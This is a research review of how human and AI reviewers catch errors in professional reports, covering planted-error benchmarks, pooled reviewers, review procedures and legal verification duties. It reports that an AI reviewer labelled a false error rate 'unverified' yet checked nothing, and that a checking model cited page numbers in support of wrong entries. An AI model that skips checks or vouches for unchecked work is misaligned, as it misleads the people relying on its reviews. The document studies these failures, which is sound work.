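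In Bamber and Ramsay's experiment, reviewers who concentrated on one type of error did worse, which is a reason for caution about separate passes. But those reviewers did not make a second pass for the other type, so the experiment doesn't settle whether one person should make two passes. A fair test would compare reviewers who make a separate pass for each type of error with reviewers who spend the same total time on two full readings.

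The table compares the procedures. It also includes combining separate full reviews, because the earlier results for spreadsheets and audit files are a useful comparison.

| Procedure | Errors it helps with | Size of effect | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that make reviewers use the text | Errors of meaning | Nearly twice as many detected in one experiment | Weak for professional work; laboratory evidence only |
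| Scenario reading | Missing, wrong or inconsistent software requirements | Higher detection rate than unguided or checklist reading; no clear advantage over focused checklists | Moderate; students and professionals, but mixed replications |
| General checklist for software requirements | None shown | No better than unguided reading | Moderate; students and professionals |
| Reminding peer reviewers of guideline items | None shown | 2.7 and 0.5 percentage points more items reported, neither significant | Good evidence of little or no effect; two trials with 421 articles |
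| Specialist check against a guideline | Omissions from research reports | 1.43 more items out of 8 in one trial; 0.25 points on a 5-point scale in another, not significant | Moderate for omissions; untested for reasoning |
| Extra statistical reviewer | Poor reporting of design and methods | 0.58 standard deviations | Moderate; two trials at one journal |
| Dividing error types between ranks | None shown | Less accurate and slower than full reviews | One experiment with 74 auditors |
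| Combining separate full reviews | Mechanical and conceptual errors | From 63% to 83% of spreadsheet errors with three people; two audit ranks together beat either alone | Fairly good; several experiments |
| Redoing more of the work | None shown | No more classification errors found, and no advantage with wrong conclusions | Weak; reviewers chose how much to redo |
| Answering before seeing the draft | Possibly wrong judgements | Unknown | Very weak; no comparison group |
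| Reading more slowly | Discrepancies | Correlation of 0.22 between time and detection | Weak; readers chose their own pace |
| Separate passes | Possibly false statements | Unknown | Indirect evidence only |

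## How well do AI reviewers find conceptual errors?

An AI reviewer is a language model, or a program that combines several, that reads a draft and lists its faults. It costs far less than a human specialist. Researchers usually test one by planting errors in papers and having other language models judge whether the review mentions each error. The share of errors caught ranges from almost nothing to 81%. Because the tests use different errors, papers and scoring rules, comparisons within a test are more informative than comparisons between tests.

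### Model, prompt and tools

In Litvak's test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 planted errors, which ranged from wrong statistics to unjustified claims about causes. The commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. Refine.ink, another commercial tool, caught 57 and cost about $50 a paper, compared with 30 cents for GPT-5.5. Newer models did not always catch more errors. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caught 59 and the later Opus 4.8 caught 52, although Litvak warns that a gap of a few errors means little in a set this small.

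Zubeldia and colleagues planted 177 errors in 15 recent astrophysics papers and 180 in 15 machine-learning papers. Roughly a quarter were in citations, a quarter in numbers, a quarter in mathematics, and the rest were "general issues", from typos to contradictions. They tested twelve systems, including their own, SKEPTHICAL, which combines models from three companies and checks some claims with algebra software, Python code and downloaded copies of the cited papers.

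They also gave three leading models prompts of different lengths. The short prompt was just a request for a referee's report. The medium one, of 471 words, listed the four types of error to look for, and the long one added almost 5,500 words of detailed instructions. The false-alarm columns show what share of a system's clear objections to unaltered papers were plainly wrong.

| System | Prompt | Astrophysics: errors caught | Astrophysics: false alarms | Machine learning: errors caught | Machine learning: false alarms |
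|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 37% | 1% | 44% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Medium | 53% | 19% | 66% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Long | 53% | 5% | 72% | 12% |
| GPT-5.5 | Short | 61% | 9% | 64% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | Medium | 69% | 17% | 76% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | Long | 61% | 3% | 81% | 13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Short | 12% | 7% | 11% | 4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Medium | 21% | 27% | 49% | 21% |
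| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Long | 37% | 6% | 51% | 23% |
| SKEPTHICAL | Its own | 71% | 3% | 77% | 4% |

With the short prompt, the share of errors caught in the same papers differed by about 50 percentage points between models. Most of the improvement from adding instructions usually came from naming the types of error. Two small models that other researchers had trained to review papers caught less than 3% of the errors in either field.

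Tools helped only when the prompt made the model use them. Zubeldia and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.7 inside Claude Code, a program that lets the model run calculations and fetch papers. With the short prompt, it read each astrophysics paper, wrote no code and caught 29% of the errors, fewer than it caught without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote 21 scripts and caught 61%. A company therefore can't judge a review tool well by its model alone.

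The rates may be slightly too high. One of the researchers rescored the reviews of one paper without seeing the AI judges' verdicts, and agreed with them on 127 of 132 decisions. In the other five, the AI judges had counted an error as caught and the researcher did not.

### Do AI reviewers miss more conceptual errors than surface errors?

The table gives the average detection rates at the three levels of error that Zubeldia and colleagues planted, for all their systems except the two small models. The first figure in each cell is for astrophysics and the second for machine learning.

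| Type of error | Subtle | Clear | Blatant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | 9%, 22% | 13%, 31% | 24%, 52% |
| Numbers | 54%, 57% | 59%, 70% | 72%, 71% |
| Mathematics | 47%, 55% | 40%, 59% | 59%, 64% |
| General issues | 54%, 71% | 41%, 45% | 69%, 81% |

The last row comes closest to a comparison of surface and conceptual errors. The subtle general issues were typos, broken references and small changes of notation. The clear ones included methods that didn't match the results and mentions of evidence that wasn't in the paper. The blatant ones included contradictions between the abstract and the body, and sweeping conclusions that the paper didn't support. The systems did worst on the clear errors. They caught the blatant ones most often, even though these were more conceptual than the typos.

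So detection did not fall steadily from surface to conceptual errors, as it did for Shafto's proofreaders. But each figure is based on only about 15 errors, and a model asked to write a referee's report may detect a typo and leave it out, as human referees probably do.

The GPT-5 checker in *To Err Is Human* doesn't show such a fall either. It caught 60% of 90 planted errors: 67% of those in mathematics, 62% in tables and figures, 56% in the text and 54% in cross-references. It caught wrong cross-references least often, even though they are close to surface errors. With so few errors, the differences may be due to chance.

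In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) tested two older models, Pixtral-Large and Qwen2.5-VL, on 145 errors in 55 machine-learning papers. They caught 12% of the errors, or 22% when the prompt told them to compare figures and claims across the paper. Pixtral did best on invalid statistical claims, such as calling a result with a p-value of 0.08 "significant", and caught about 70% of them. Spotting such an error takes some knowledge of statistics but requires reading only one sentence. Neither model caught any reversed trends, such as a statement that accuracy falls with depth when the tables show it rising. Alharbi concludes that the models found only surface weaknesses and missed conceptual ones, but doesn't report counts for either type.

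Whether an AI reviewer catches an error may depend more on how far it has to look for the contradicting evidence than on how conceptual the error is. People often miss conceptual errors because they lack knowledge of the subject, but a language model contains a great deal of information about most subjects. For example, the checker in *To Err Is Human* detected, without any search tool, that a published paper had overstated the size of a well-known dataset a hundredfold. A person would have had to work in that field or look up the size.

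Unlike some human referees, AI reviewers also don't seem to stop when they find a fatal flaw. Zubeldia and colleagues found that the systems caught 47% of errors when the worst of the other three errors in the same copy was subtle, 50% when it was clear and 45% when it was blatant. The differences were not significant.

### Conclusions that do not follow

The most discouraging result concerns the sort of error the Leeds consultant made about delivery hours. In *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, Dycke and Gurevych (2025) used a language model to damage the reasoning in 133 papers accepted at AI conferences. Some versions presented a correlation as a cause or removed the conditions attached to a finding. Others weakened a result that a conclusion depended on, or added a conclusion that no experiment supported. For comparison, they also made harmless changes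 to the same papers, such as switching between British and American spelling or adding minor language errors.

A review of a paper with faulty reasoning should comment more on the soundness of the research, contain a smaller share of praise and give a lower score. But none of the AI systems changed its reviews significantly more for faulty reasoning than for harmless edits.

The AI reviewers may still have caught some of the faults. Dycke and Gurevych measured how much the reviews changed on average, not how many mentioned the planted error. To check their measure, they paraphrased a review of the original paper, added a comment about the fault and lowered the score, and the measure detected the difference. But a paraphrase stays close to the original, whereas the AI reviewers often made substantially different points after a harmless edit to the paper. The measure could easily miss one relevant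 comment among those differences.

Fang, Feng and Gurevych (2026), in *ProReviewer*, tested their system and others on 115 papers from the same collection, each with one planted error. Their system keeps a log of claims to verify and questions to resolve, and uses it to decide which section to read next. It caught 27% of the errors. The best of the other systems caught 21%, although its model was about 50 times as large, and the worst caught 2%.

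These rates are low partly because of the scoring. Fang and colleagues counted an error only if the review listed it as a weakness, and ProReviewer sometimes logged an error but left it out of the review. Readers in Baker's experiments did something similar when they noticed a problem and dismissed it. Some of the planted errors may also have been unfair. Three researchers checked a sample of the damaged papers and judged that 90% of the edits harmed the reasoning, but they agreed only weakly about which ones did.

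Both studies mostly used weaker models than GPT-5.5 with a long prompt, so their results may be a poor guide to the best current systems. The errors also seem harder to catch. A reviewer can find a contradiction between the abstract and the body by comparing the two, but a causal claim may contradict nothing else in the paper, so the reviewer has to ask whether the experiment could have shown it.

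### Omissions and outside sources

Like people, AI reviewers have trouble noticing omissions. Seven of Litvak's 100 errors were missed by every system, and all seven were omissions. In one case, he had deleted a paper's information about preregistration (a public record of the planned analysis) and its statement that it reported all measures and exclusions. Without these, a reader can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and reported only the one that worked. Litvak also cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even when they had both versions of the document.

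Wrong statements about other papers were the hardest errors to catch for the systems that Zubeldia and colleagues tested, because the evidence is in another document. In astrophysics, SKEPTHICAL, which has to download cited papers, caught 47% of these errors, and no other system caught more than 27%. Claude Code could download cited papers but never did. In machine learning, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus with the long prompt each caught 58% without opening any cited paper, while SKEPTHICAL caught 53%. Their training apparently covered that literature well enough for them to recognise many of the errors.

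SKEPTHICAL's citation check mostly failed because it never selected the sentence containing the error. It checks about one important statement for every 10,000 characters, up to ten, plus up to three more that look suspicious. Human reviewers also miss errors when they don't realise that a claim needs looking up, as happened with the teaching video about meiosis.

AI reviewers can also miss errors even when they have the source. In *Expediting data extraction using a large language model* (2025), a model checked a table of data that people had taken from research documents. The researchers inserted ten wrong publication dates, and the model confirmed nine of them as correct. It also missed all 40 wrong cells that they created by swapping rows and columns, and cited page numbers to support the wrong entries. These citations make the misses worse, because a reader will probably assume that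 the model found the figures on those pages.

### Pooling AI reviewers

Different systems miss different errors, so combining them can catch many more. In Litvak's test, the general-purpose models together caught 91 of the 93 errors found by any system. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. A company that pays for several AI reviews should therefore use different models.

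The systems tended to miss the same errors, however. If their misses had been independent, the eleven systems on Litvak's list would almost certainly have caught all 100 errors between them. Together they caught most of the errors that at least one good system could find, but they all tended to miss certain omissions, which adding more systems of the same kind would probably not fix.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured how much the errors caught by different AI reviewers overlapped on the astrophysics papers. SKEPTHICAL and Claude Code with the long prompt caught 80% and 91% of the numerical errors. There was almost no correlation between which errors each caught, so together they should have caught about 98%. The same calculation for citation errors gives about 60%, compared with 47% and 27% separately.

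### Can a model find its own mistakes?

Pooling matters more when an AI system also wrote the draft. If a model counts head-office rent as a saving because it uses the wrong method to calculate savings, the same model may miss the error when it reviews the report. Human reviewers can share an author's wrong method too, but a company can unknowingly use one model to both write and review every report it produces.

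The planted-error tests offer only weak evidence on whether a model is worse at finding its own errors. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro planted the machine-learning errors for Zubeldia and colleagues, and another model planted the astrophysics ones. With the long prompt, Gemini caught 14 percentage points more of the errors in machine learning than in astrophysics, while Claude and GPT-5.5 each caught 19 to 20 points more. Gemini may therefore have been slightly worse at finding the errors it had planted, but the difference could easily be chance.

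Alharbi had Pixtral propose the errors it was later tested on. With the ordinary prompt, Pixtral missed more than 80% of them. A model can evidently invent an error and still fail to notice it in a long paper. But a model told to plant an error has a correct version in front of it, whereas a model doesn't recognise a shared fault as wrong.

In the hardware experiment described earlier, which is closer to the real situation, AI reviewers missed bugs that language models had made by accident about three times as often as planted ones. Shared faults would produce this result, but the accidental bugs may also have been harder to find. To separate the explanations, researchers could have several models write reports, have experts find the errors, and test whether each model misses more errors in its own reports than in the others'.

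### False alarms and long lists of comments

The low false-alarm rates in the first table are probably minimum estimates, because ambiguous objections did not count as false. The AI judges agreed with each other much less about false alarms than about planted errors, and no person checked their verdicts. Objections to mathematics were the least reliable. The judges rejected 30% of them in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning, compared with 3% of general objections.

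In *To Err Is Human*, people checked 316 flags raised by an AI checker and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The checker, which uses a second AI reviewer to remove doubtful flags, raised about five per paper, and on average fewer than one of these was false. The researchers were judging their own system and chose only papers in which it had flagged at least one potentially serious mistake, so its precision may differ for other papers.

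A human reader can deal with five comments quickly, but GPT-5.5 made 512 on Litvak's ten papers, or about 51 per paper, to catch 71 planted errors. The eleven systems together made 3,641, or about 364 per paper. At one minute each, the comments on a single paper would take about six hours to read. Many must have been duplicates that a program could merge, and many of the others may have been correct. But some were probably mistaken or matters of taste, and a reviewer who has dismissed thirty of these may dismiss the next comment too quickly.

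Readers also can't rely on a model's overall score to decide which papers need more attention. Alharbi's two models gave every group of papers an average score between 7.0 and 8.1 out of 10. Human reviewers gave the clear rejections an average of 3.4 and the clear acceptances an average of 6.8.

### People working with AI reviewers

All these detection rates are for AI systems working alone, and none of the tests gave the same planted errors to human reviewers. GPT-5.5's 71 out of 100 isn't directly comparable with the quarter to a third of major errors that medical reviewers reported, because the errors, papers and instructions were all different. Litvak has published his altered papers, which he says makes them useless for testing future AI systems, but they would still be suitable for testing people.

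In 2024, OpenAI trained a model to criticise code that ChatGPT had written, and it caught more bugs than paid human reviewers. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, but reported fewer that didn't exist. Models have changed a great deal since then, and a business report is harder to check than a short program.

Whether a person adds anything else depends on how they use the AI's list. Suppose an AI reviewer catches 60% of the errors in a report and a person would catch 30%, independently. Together they will catch 72% if the person reads the report before looking at the list, but at most 60% if the person only checks the items on it, and less if they wrongly dismiss some. The experiment with Microsoft Word's checker suggests that many people would only check the listed items without meaning to, because good readers missed more of the unmarked errors when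 the checker was on.

Showing the evidence for each criticism may make the list easier to check. ProReviewer links each criticism to log entries that record where in the paper the evidence is. Two people checked 120 criticisms and found that for 84%, the log entries both supported the criticism and described the paper accurately. Many of the failures came from misread tables, which a person can spot by looking at the table. Fang and colleagues did not measure how long the checking took, or whether it led people to find errors that ProReviewer had missed.

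## How should a review of AI-written professional work be designed and tested?

Nobody appears to have tested a complete procedure for reviewing AI-written reports. The eight steps below combine what has worked in separate experiments, mostly on drafts by people, with judgement where there are no experiments. An invented case shows how they fit together. A Danish maker of electric cargo bikes asks a consultancy whether it should start selling in Ireland, and the consultancy's AI system writes a 30-page draft that includes this paragraph:

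> Irish customers bought 60,000 electric bikes last year. With a 5% share, which is typical for a new entrant, the company would sell 3,000 bikes in its third year. At a margin of €900 a bike, that brings in €2.7 million, against €1.5 million to run a Dublin subsidiary. The profit of €1.2 million a year would repay the initial €3 million investment in two and a half years. We recommend opening the subsidiary.

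The spelling and the sums are right, but the recommendation is wrong.

| Step | Who does it | Support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rank the claims by the cost of being wrong | The consultant in charge | Judgement |
| 2. Give every claim a source, a calculation or a stated assumption | The consultant in charge | Judgement, and a theoretical model |
| 3. Check spelling, arithmetic and citations | Software | Trial evidence for spelling; planted-error tests of AI checkers |
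| 4. Write down the expected method and contents before reading | First reviewer | Indirect evidence |
| 5. Answer directed questions | First reviewer | Indirect evidence from laboratory experiments; mixed trials in software |
| 6. Redo a sample of the work | First reviewer | Judgement; one experiment found no benefit |
| 7. Review independently for conceptual errors | Second reviewer with relevant knowledge | Trial evidence from auditing, spreadsheets and journals |
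| 8. Apply a release rule | A partner who did not review the draft | Judgement |

### Before the reviewer sees the draft

The reviewer has to write down what they expect before reading anything, so someone else should do the first three steps. Here, the consultant who ordered the draft from the AI system does them.

The draft makes 46 checkable claims, and the recommendation depends on six of them: the size of the market, the 5% share, the margin, the running costs, the investment, and a statement elsewhere in the draft that no strong competitor sells in Ireland. On the draft's own figures, the subsidiary breaks even at about 1,670 bikes a year, so a share of 2.7% would turn the profit into a loss. A wrong population figure for Cork probably wouldn't change the client's decision. The ranking determines how much time each claim gets, but the other 40 still need some checking because the consultant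 may have ranked one too low.

The consultant then has the AI system attach a source or calculation to every claim, or label it as an assumption. This makes errors quicker to find. In Lijo's model of checking, halving the time it takes to find an error also halves the share of drafts that are sent out with an error still in them. Nobody has tested this prediction on people.

Software checks the draft next. It can't find the market survey that the AI system cited for the 5% share, so the consultant relabels the share as an assumption. The software also finds that the price list in the appendix implies a margin of €700, not €900. At €700, the yearly profit would be €0.6 million and the investment would take five years to repay.

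Software can't be expected to find every important error. Panko (2007), in *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing*, doubts that an error-checking program could detect a cost that the developer forgot to include. Supporters of such programs had suggested that the omission would leave a blank row, but Panko thinks this is unlikely. He also points out that a formula can be wrong without looking wrong.

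*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulated a similar combination of ranking and software for American food benefits. Staff could check the cases that a statistical model rated most likely to contain a payment error, the specific discrepancies that an AI system flagged, or both. Using the risk ranking alone cost about seven times as much as combining the two. But the simulation assumed that the AI system would flag 80% of the errors visible in a file and that 80% of its flags would be correct. It also assumed that the system could never flag income an applicant had not disclosed, since the file would contain no trace of it.

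### What the reviewers do

Before reading the draft, the first reviewer reads the client's brief and spends half an hour listing what a good answer would contain: how many cargo bikes people buy in Ireland, at what prices and from whom, who would repair the company's bikes, whether it could sell through a distributor instead, what it would cost to pull out, and a cash forecast for each year. The draft doesn't cover repairs or distributors, and it has a single payback calculation instead of a yearly cash forecast. A reviewer who had read the draft first might not have noticed these gaps.

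Someone who did not write the draft should write the directed questions, and answering them should require the reviewer to open the sources. One question for this report is "Which kinds of bike does the 60,000 include?" The source is real and the figure is correct, so software would not flag it, but the figure covers all electric bikes sold, of which only 5,000 were cargo bikes. Five percent of 5,000 is 250 bikes a year, and at that volume the subsidiary would lose well over €1 million a year. This is the worst error in the report, and a reviewer who only confirmed that 60,000 appears in the source would have missed it.

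The reviewer then recalculates the payback period from the brief, because dividing €3 million by €1.2 million again would only repeat the draft's answer of two and a half years. The reviewer assumes sales of 500, 1,500 and 3,000 bikes in the first three years and calculates the profit or loss for each. Even with the draft's own margin, the subsidiary loses €1.05 million in the first year and €0.15 million in the second, then earns €1.2 million in the third. After three years it has recovered none of the investment. Repayment takes five and a half years, longer than the draft estimated, because the draft assumed the third year's profit from the start.

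The reviewer also redoes a random ten of the 40 less important claims. Finding all ten correct is only modest reassurance, because even if nine of the 40 were wrong, a random ten would all be correct about one time in twenty.

Panko collects figures from software inspection that suggest reviewers find fewer errors when they hurry. In one set, from Russell (1991), inspectors found errors in 3.7% of lines at 150 lines an hour, 1.5% at 450 and 0.8% at 750. These figures don't come from controlled trials, so the pattern may partly reflect teams going slowly through code they already distrust. Still, detection fell much more steeply with speed than the weak link between time and detection among readers of the heart failure report would suggest.

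The second reviewer should know something the first doesn't and should work from a copy without the first reviewer's comments. Someone who has launched a product through Irish bike shops could probably judge the 5% share better than another generalist consultant.

The consultancy should decide the conditions for releasing the report before the review begins, because people tend to accept more doubts near a deadline. For this report, the partner might require that a named person has confirmed each of the six main claims, that every objection has a written answer, and that a reviewer rereads the whole report if the last reader found a serious error.

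Repeat inspections seem to be rare in practice. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) describes a survey at Hewlett-Packard in which more than half of respondents had never inspected anything a second time. At AT&T, some teams skipped a second inspection even when their data indicated that they needed one.

A release rule based on the number of errors found is unreliable. Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) point out in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* that a low count can mean a good document or a poor inspection, and that inspectors who need a minimum count to pass may stop when they reach it. They also cite a study in which people's estimates of the share of defects they had found had a median error of zero. That is surprising, given how overconfident auditors and spreadsheet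 developers are, but a median of zero could still include many estimates that were far too high and as many that were far too low.

### How much does another reader add?

If each reader has probability p of finding any given error, independently of the other readers, then n readers together find 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ of the errors. A p of 0.3 is realistic. The median inspection in *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found 30% of the defects, although the range was 8.5% to 92.7%. Five readers at that rate would find 83%.

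The formula is too optimistic if some errors are harder to catch than others. Suppose that half the errors each have a 0.6 probability of being caught, and the other half have a probability of zero because no reader knows enough to see them. The average is still 0.3, so a single reader's results look the same as if every error had that probability.

| Readers | Every error at 0.3 | Half at 0.6, half at 0 |
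|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 51% | 42% |
| 3 | 66% | 47% |
| 4 | 76% | 49% |
| 5 | 83% | 49% |

Real teams fall short of the formula too. Panko describes an experiment by Johnson and Tjahjono (1997) in which individuals found 23% of the planted errors in some software and the average team of three found 44%. Three independent readers would have found 54% if all the errors were equally hard to find. The evidence on larger teams conflicts. El-Emam and Laitenberger describe an experiment in which two inspectors did significantly better than one and about as well as four. But in company data from Weller (1993), which Panko cites, teams of four found errors in 2.8% of lines and teams of three in 1.8%.

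*Context Engineering* (2026), a guide to working with AI tools, applies the formula to two tools that each detect 55% of errors and calculates that together they will detect 80%. This assumes that the tools miss errors independently, which is doubtful because language models tend to miss the same omissions. The 55% is also the share of 200 interactions in which the first output was acceptable, not a detection rate.

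The choice of second reader matters more than the number of readers. In the right-hand column, a third, fourth and fifth reader of the same kind together add seven percentage points to the share of errors caught. One reader with a 0.6 probability of catching each error in the half that those readers cannot see would add 30 points.

### Estimating how many errors remain

Two independent readers can also estimate how many errors they both missed. The mathematician George Polya explained how on a single page: Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, supposes that one reader finds A misprints, the other finds B, and C of these are the same. If the text contains M misprints and the readers notice each one with probabilities p and q, then on average

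A ≈ Mp, B ≈ Mq, and, if they work independently, C ≈ Mpq.

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third cancels p and q:

AB/C ≈ (Mp × Mq)/(Mpq) = M

If one reader finds A misprints, another finds B, and C of them are the same, the two readers have found A + B − C misprints and about (A − C)(B − C)/C remain that both missed. For example, suppose one reader finds 30 misprints, the other finds 24, and 20 are the same. The second reader caught two thirds of the first reader's misprints, so the 24 are probably about two thirds of the total, which would be about 36. The readers have found 34 of them, so about two remain.

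Biologists estimate animal populations in the same way, using a method called capture-recapture. They mark the animals they catch, then count how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Cardinalities in proofreading* (2025) notes that no rigorous theorem had supported Polya's argument and supplies one.

The formula assumes that all errors are equally easy to find. Suppose a report contains 20 surface errors and 20 conceptual errors, and each reader has a 0.9 probability of finding any given surface error and a 0.2 probability of finding any given conceptual error. The table shows the average results.

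| Errors | In the report | Found by each reader | Found by both | Estimate (AB/C) | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surface | 20 | 18 | 16.2 | 20 | 0.2 |
| Conceptual | 20 | 4 | 0.8 | 20 | 12.8 |
| All | 40 | 22 | 17 | 28.5 | 13 |

Together, the readers found 27 different errors and missed 13, almost all of them conceptual. The estimated total is only 28.5, which makes the report look nearly clean. The estimate is too low because most of the errors they found were easy to spot, so the readers largely found the same ones.

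Estimating the two types of error separately gives the right answer when the counts equal their averages, but the counts of conceptual errors are too small to rely on. There is a 44% chance that the readers find no conceptual errors in common, in which case the formula divides by zero. The statistician Chapman's correction, (A + 1)(B + 1)/(C + 1) − 1, avoids this. If each reader finds four conceptual errors, the corrected estimate is 24 when they have none in common and 11.5 when they have one, so a single chance overlap cuts it by about half.

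Separate estimates also can't reveal errors that neither reviewer is able to see. If both reviewers of the bike report had accepted 60,000 as the market size, that error would not have affected any of the counts. *Estimating the observable population size from biased samples* (2016) describes the general problem that samples overrepresent individuals that are easy to catch.

The readers must also work independently. If they compare notes, they will report more of the same errors, and the estimate will be too low. The estimate will be too high if one concentrates on figures and the other on arguments, because they will find fewer errors in common. Giving two reviewers different tasks is probably the better way to find errors, but a consultancy that does this shouldn't use their results in this formula.

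Briand and colleagues tested more elaborate versions on requirements documents with between 15 and 29 known defects. They combined the results of real inspectors to form teams of two to six. The estimates were generally too low. With fewer than four inspectors, no version met the researchers' standard of a typical error within 20%. The best version for three inspectors, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others, typically gave estimates 27% too low. A later study, *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors*, favours a different family of estimators that needs fewer inspectors.

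El-Emam and Laitenberger were more positive about teams of two, because they asked whether the estimate led to the right decision about a second inspection, which it can do even when it is far off. They simulated 48 situations that varied in the mix of easy and hard defects and in the inspectors' abilities. Chapman's version did best, and using it was better than never inspecting again. For the bike report, a high estimate would be a good reason to read it again, but stopping because of a low one would be poorly justified.

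### Testing the review with planted errors

A consultancy can measure its reviewers more directly by planting errors. If it puts 20 conceptual errors into draft reports and the reviewers find six, the detection rate is 30%, but with so few errors the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15% to 52%. If reviewers using a new procedure then find ten of another 20, the improvement could easily be due to chance. With 100 planted errors and 30 found, the interval would be 22% to 40%, so it makes sense to combine results from a year of reports. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger, because errors in the same report, or read by the same person, are not independent.

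The share of planted errors that reviewers find can also be used to estimate roughly how many natural errors there are. If reviewers found 30% of the planted errors and three natural errors of the same kind, there were probably about ten natural errors in total, and about seven remain. The ends of the interval give a total of anywhere from 6 to about 20. This assumes that planted and natural errors are equally hard to find, but AI reviewers, at least, have missed more of the natural ones.

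The best errors to plant in a test are probably modeled on real ones. A firm could keep a list of the mistakes that clients or colleagues found late in AI drafts, such as a market figure that covers too many products, and put similar mistakes into other reports. It should also create omissions by deleting a cost or a risk that the draft originally covered. It should report the detection rate for each type of error, count false alarms, and record the time reviewers spend.

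Reviewers shouldn't know which drafts contain planted errors, and many drafts should contain none. If every test report has ten errors, reviewers will be more alert than usual, and they will catch a higher share of errors than they would in ordinary work.

Planted errors can reach the client, because a review that finds six of 20 leaves 14 in the file. Whoever plants the errors has to log the place, the original wording and the change before the review starts. Afterwards that person should remove every planted error, including those the reviewers reported, and use software to compare the result with the clean version. Reviewers may have rewritten other passages to agree with a false figure, so somebody has to read those changes too. It is safer to plant errors only in a copy that will never go out, and to transfer the reviewers' corrections of real errors to the real report by hand. An old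 report that the client already has would be safer still, provided the reviewers haven't seen it.

### When is checking worth the time?

How much checking to do depends on the time it takes and the harm the errors would cause, as well as on detection rates. *Hazards of optimal proofreading* describes a 1982 model by Yang, Wackerly and Rosalsky that weighs the cost of each further reading against the cost of the errors left in the text. The model assumes that every error is equally likely to be found on each reading, the same assumption that makes Polya's formula misleading.

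Lijo's experiment with an AI reviewer used a simpler rule. Each brief contained nine figures and at most one of them was wrong. Looking up a figure cost three minutes, so a full check cost 27, and it always found the error. An error that reached the client cost ten hours, or 600 minutes. If a share q of drafts contains an error, not checking costs 600q minutes per draft on average. Full checking is cheaper when

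600q > 27, or q > 4.5%.

In general, a check is worth making if the chance of an error is greater than the time the check takes divided by the loss it would prevent, measured in hours. Suppose it takes two hours to find out which bikes the 60,000 includes, and a wrong market size would cause a loss equivalent to 1,000 hours. The check is worth making if the chance of an error is above 0.2%, or about 0.7% if the reviewer would notice the error only 30% of the time. A five-minute check of Cork's population that would save ten minutes of embarrassment is worthwhile only if the figure is more than 50% likely to be wrong. The estimated loss should include the client's losses, since a firm that counts only its own will check too little.

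The AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, had these costs in its prompt but followed the rule only roughly. When told that 2% of drafts contained an error, it should not have made a full check, and it checked nothing in three quarters of reviews. At 5%, a full check cost slightly less than no check, but the reviewer checked every figure in only 54% of reviews. From 10% upwards, it always checked everything.

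It also nearly always checked either all the figures or none, although checking one would have taken less total time at low error rates. Its first lookup found the error about a third of the time, because it was good at picking out suspicious figures. At an error rate of 5%, the total would have been about 23 minutes per draft with one lookup, compared with 27 with a full check and 30 with none.

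A false track record did much more harm. When Lijo told the reviewer that the error rate was 3% instead of the true 30%, the reviewer saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to errors that got through. Telling it to treat the 3% as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, it called the figure unverified and then checked nothing. Lijo cites another study in which removing misleading information worked better than warning AI reviewers about it. A firm should therefore not tell its AI reviewers how accurate the drafting system is unless it has measured that accuracy itself.

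To be 95% confident that a system's error rate is below 4.5%, a firm needs to check about 67 drafts of the same kind fully and find no errors. For errors that checkers often miss, finding none in 67 drafts would be much weaker evidence of a low error rate.

### Professional duties to verify

Lawyers and auditors have less freedom to skip a check because it doesn't seem worth the time. Under existing duties, the person who signs the work is responsible for it. Courts and regulators have mostly applied those duties to work done with AI, and some have recently added rules specific to AI.

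Legal 500's *Law Firm Escapes Sanctions By Having Clear Policy For Use Of AI* (2026) describes a Delaware case, *Leiske v. Kidd*, in which a partner signed a brief containing invented quotations and wrong descriptions of real cases. After the other side complained, he blamed an oversight in a paralegal's citation check and filed a corrected brief. He fixed the surface error by removing the quotation marks from the invented quotations, but he left the conceptual error, the wrong descriptions of the cases, which a reader was now less likely to notice. The court sanctioned him personally in November 2026.

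The American Bar Association's model rules already forbid lawyers from making false statements of fact or law to a court. National Law Review's *Citation Not Found* reports that a growing number of judges in Manhattan have added rules about AI. The most common rule requires lawyers to certify either that they didn't use AI or that somebody reviewed its output for accuracy.

Two sets of rules that took effect on 1 September 2026 cover what cited sources say as well as whether they exist. In Ontario, according to Mondaq's *Ontario’s New AI Rules*, a lawyer must sign a statement that every authority in a written argument is genuine and supports the point for which it is cited. Expert witnesses must certify that their sources are authentic and their quotations accurate. Mondaq's *New High Court Practice Direction On The Responsible Use Of GenAI* explains that Ireland's High Court requires people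 to verify that the sources in AI-generated material exist and are relevant. The Journal's *Using AI in court?* adds that checking with another AI tool is not enough. An Irish law firm could still use an AI reviewer to find suspicious passages, but a person would have to verify the sources.

England and Wales rely more on general duties. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* describes the regulator's approach as an addition to lawyers' existing obligations of competence and supervision. The Administrative Court's 2026 guide requires "reasonable care" with AI tools, and *New Judicial Review Guidance Explained* (Lancefield, 2026) lists possible penalties from costs to referral to the police. The Civil Justice Council, which advises on court rules, has recommended a new practice direction that would bring the existing approach together. The council, whose recommendations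 are not yet rules, wants responsibility to stay with lawyers and their regulators, according to Lewis Silkin's *CJC Final Report On AI And Court Documents* (2026).

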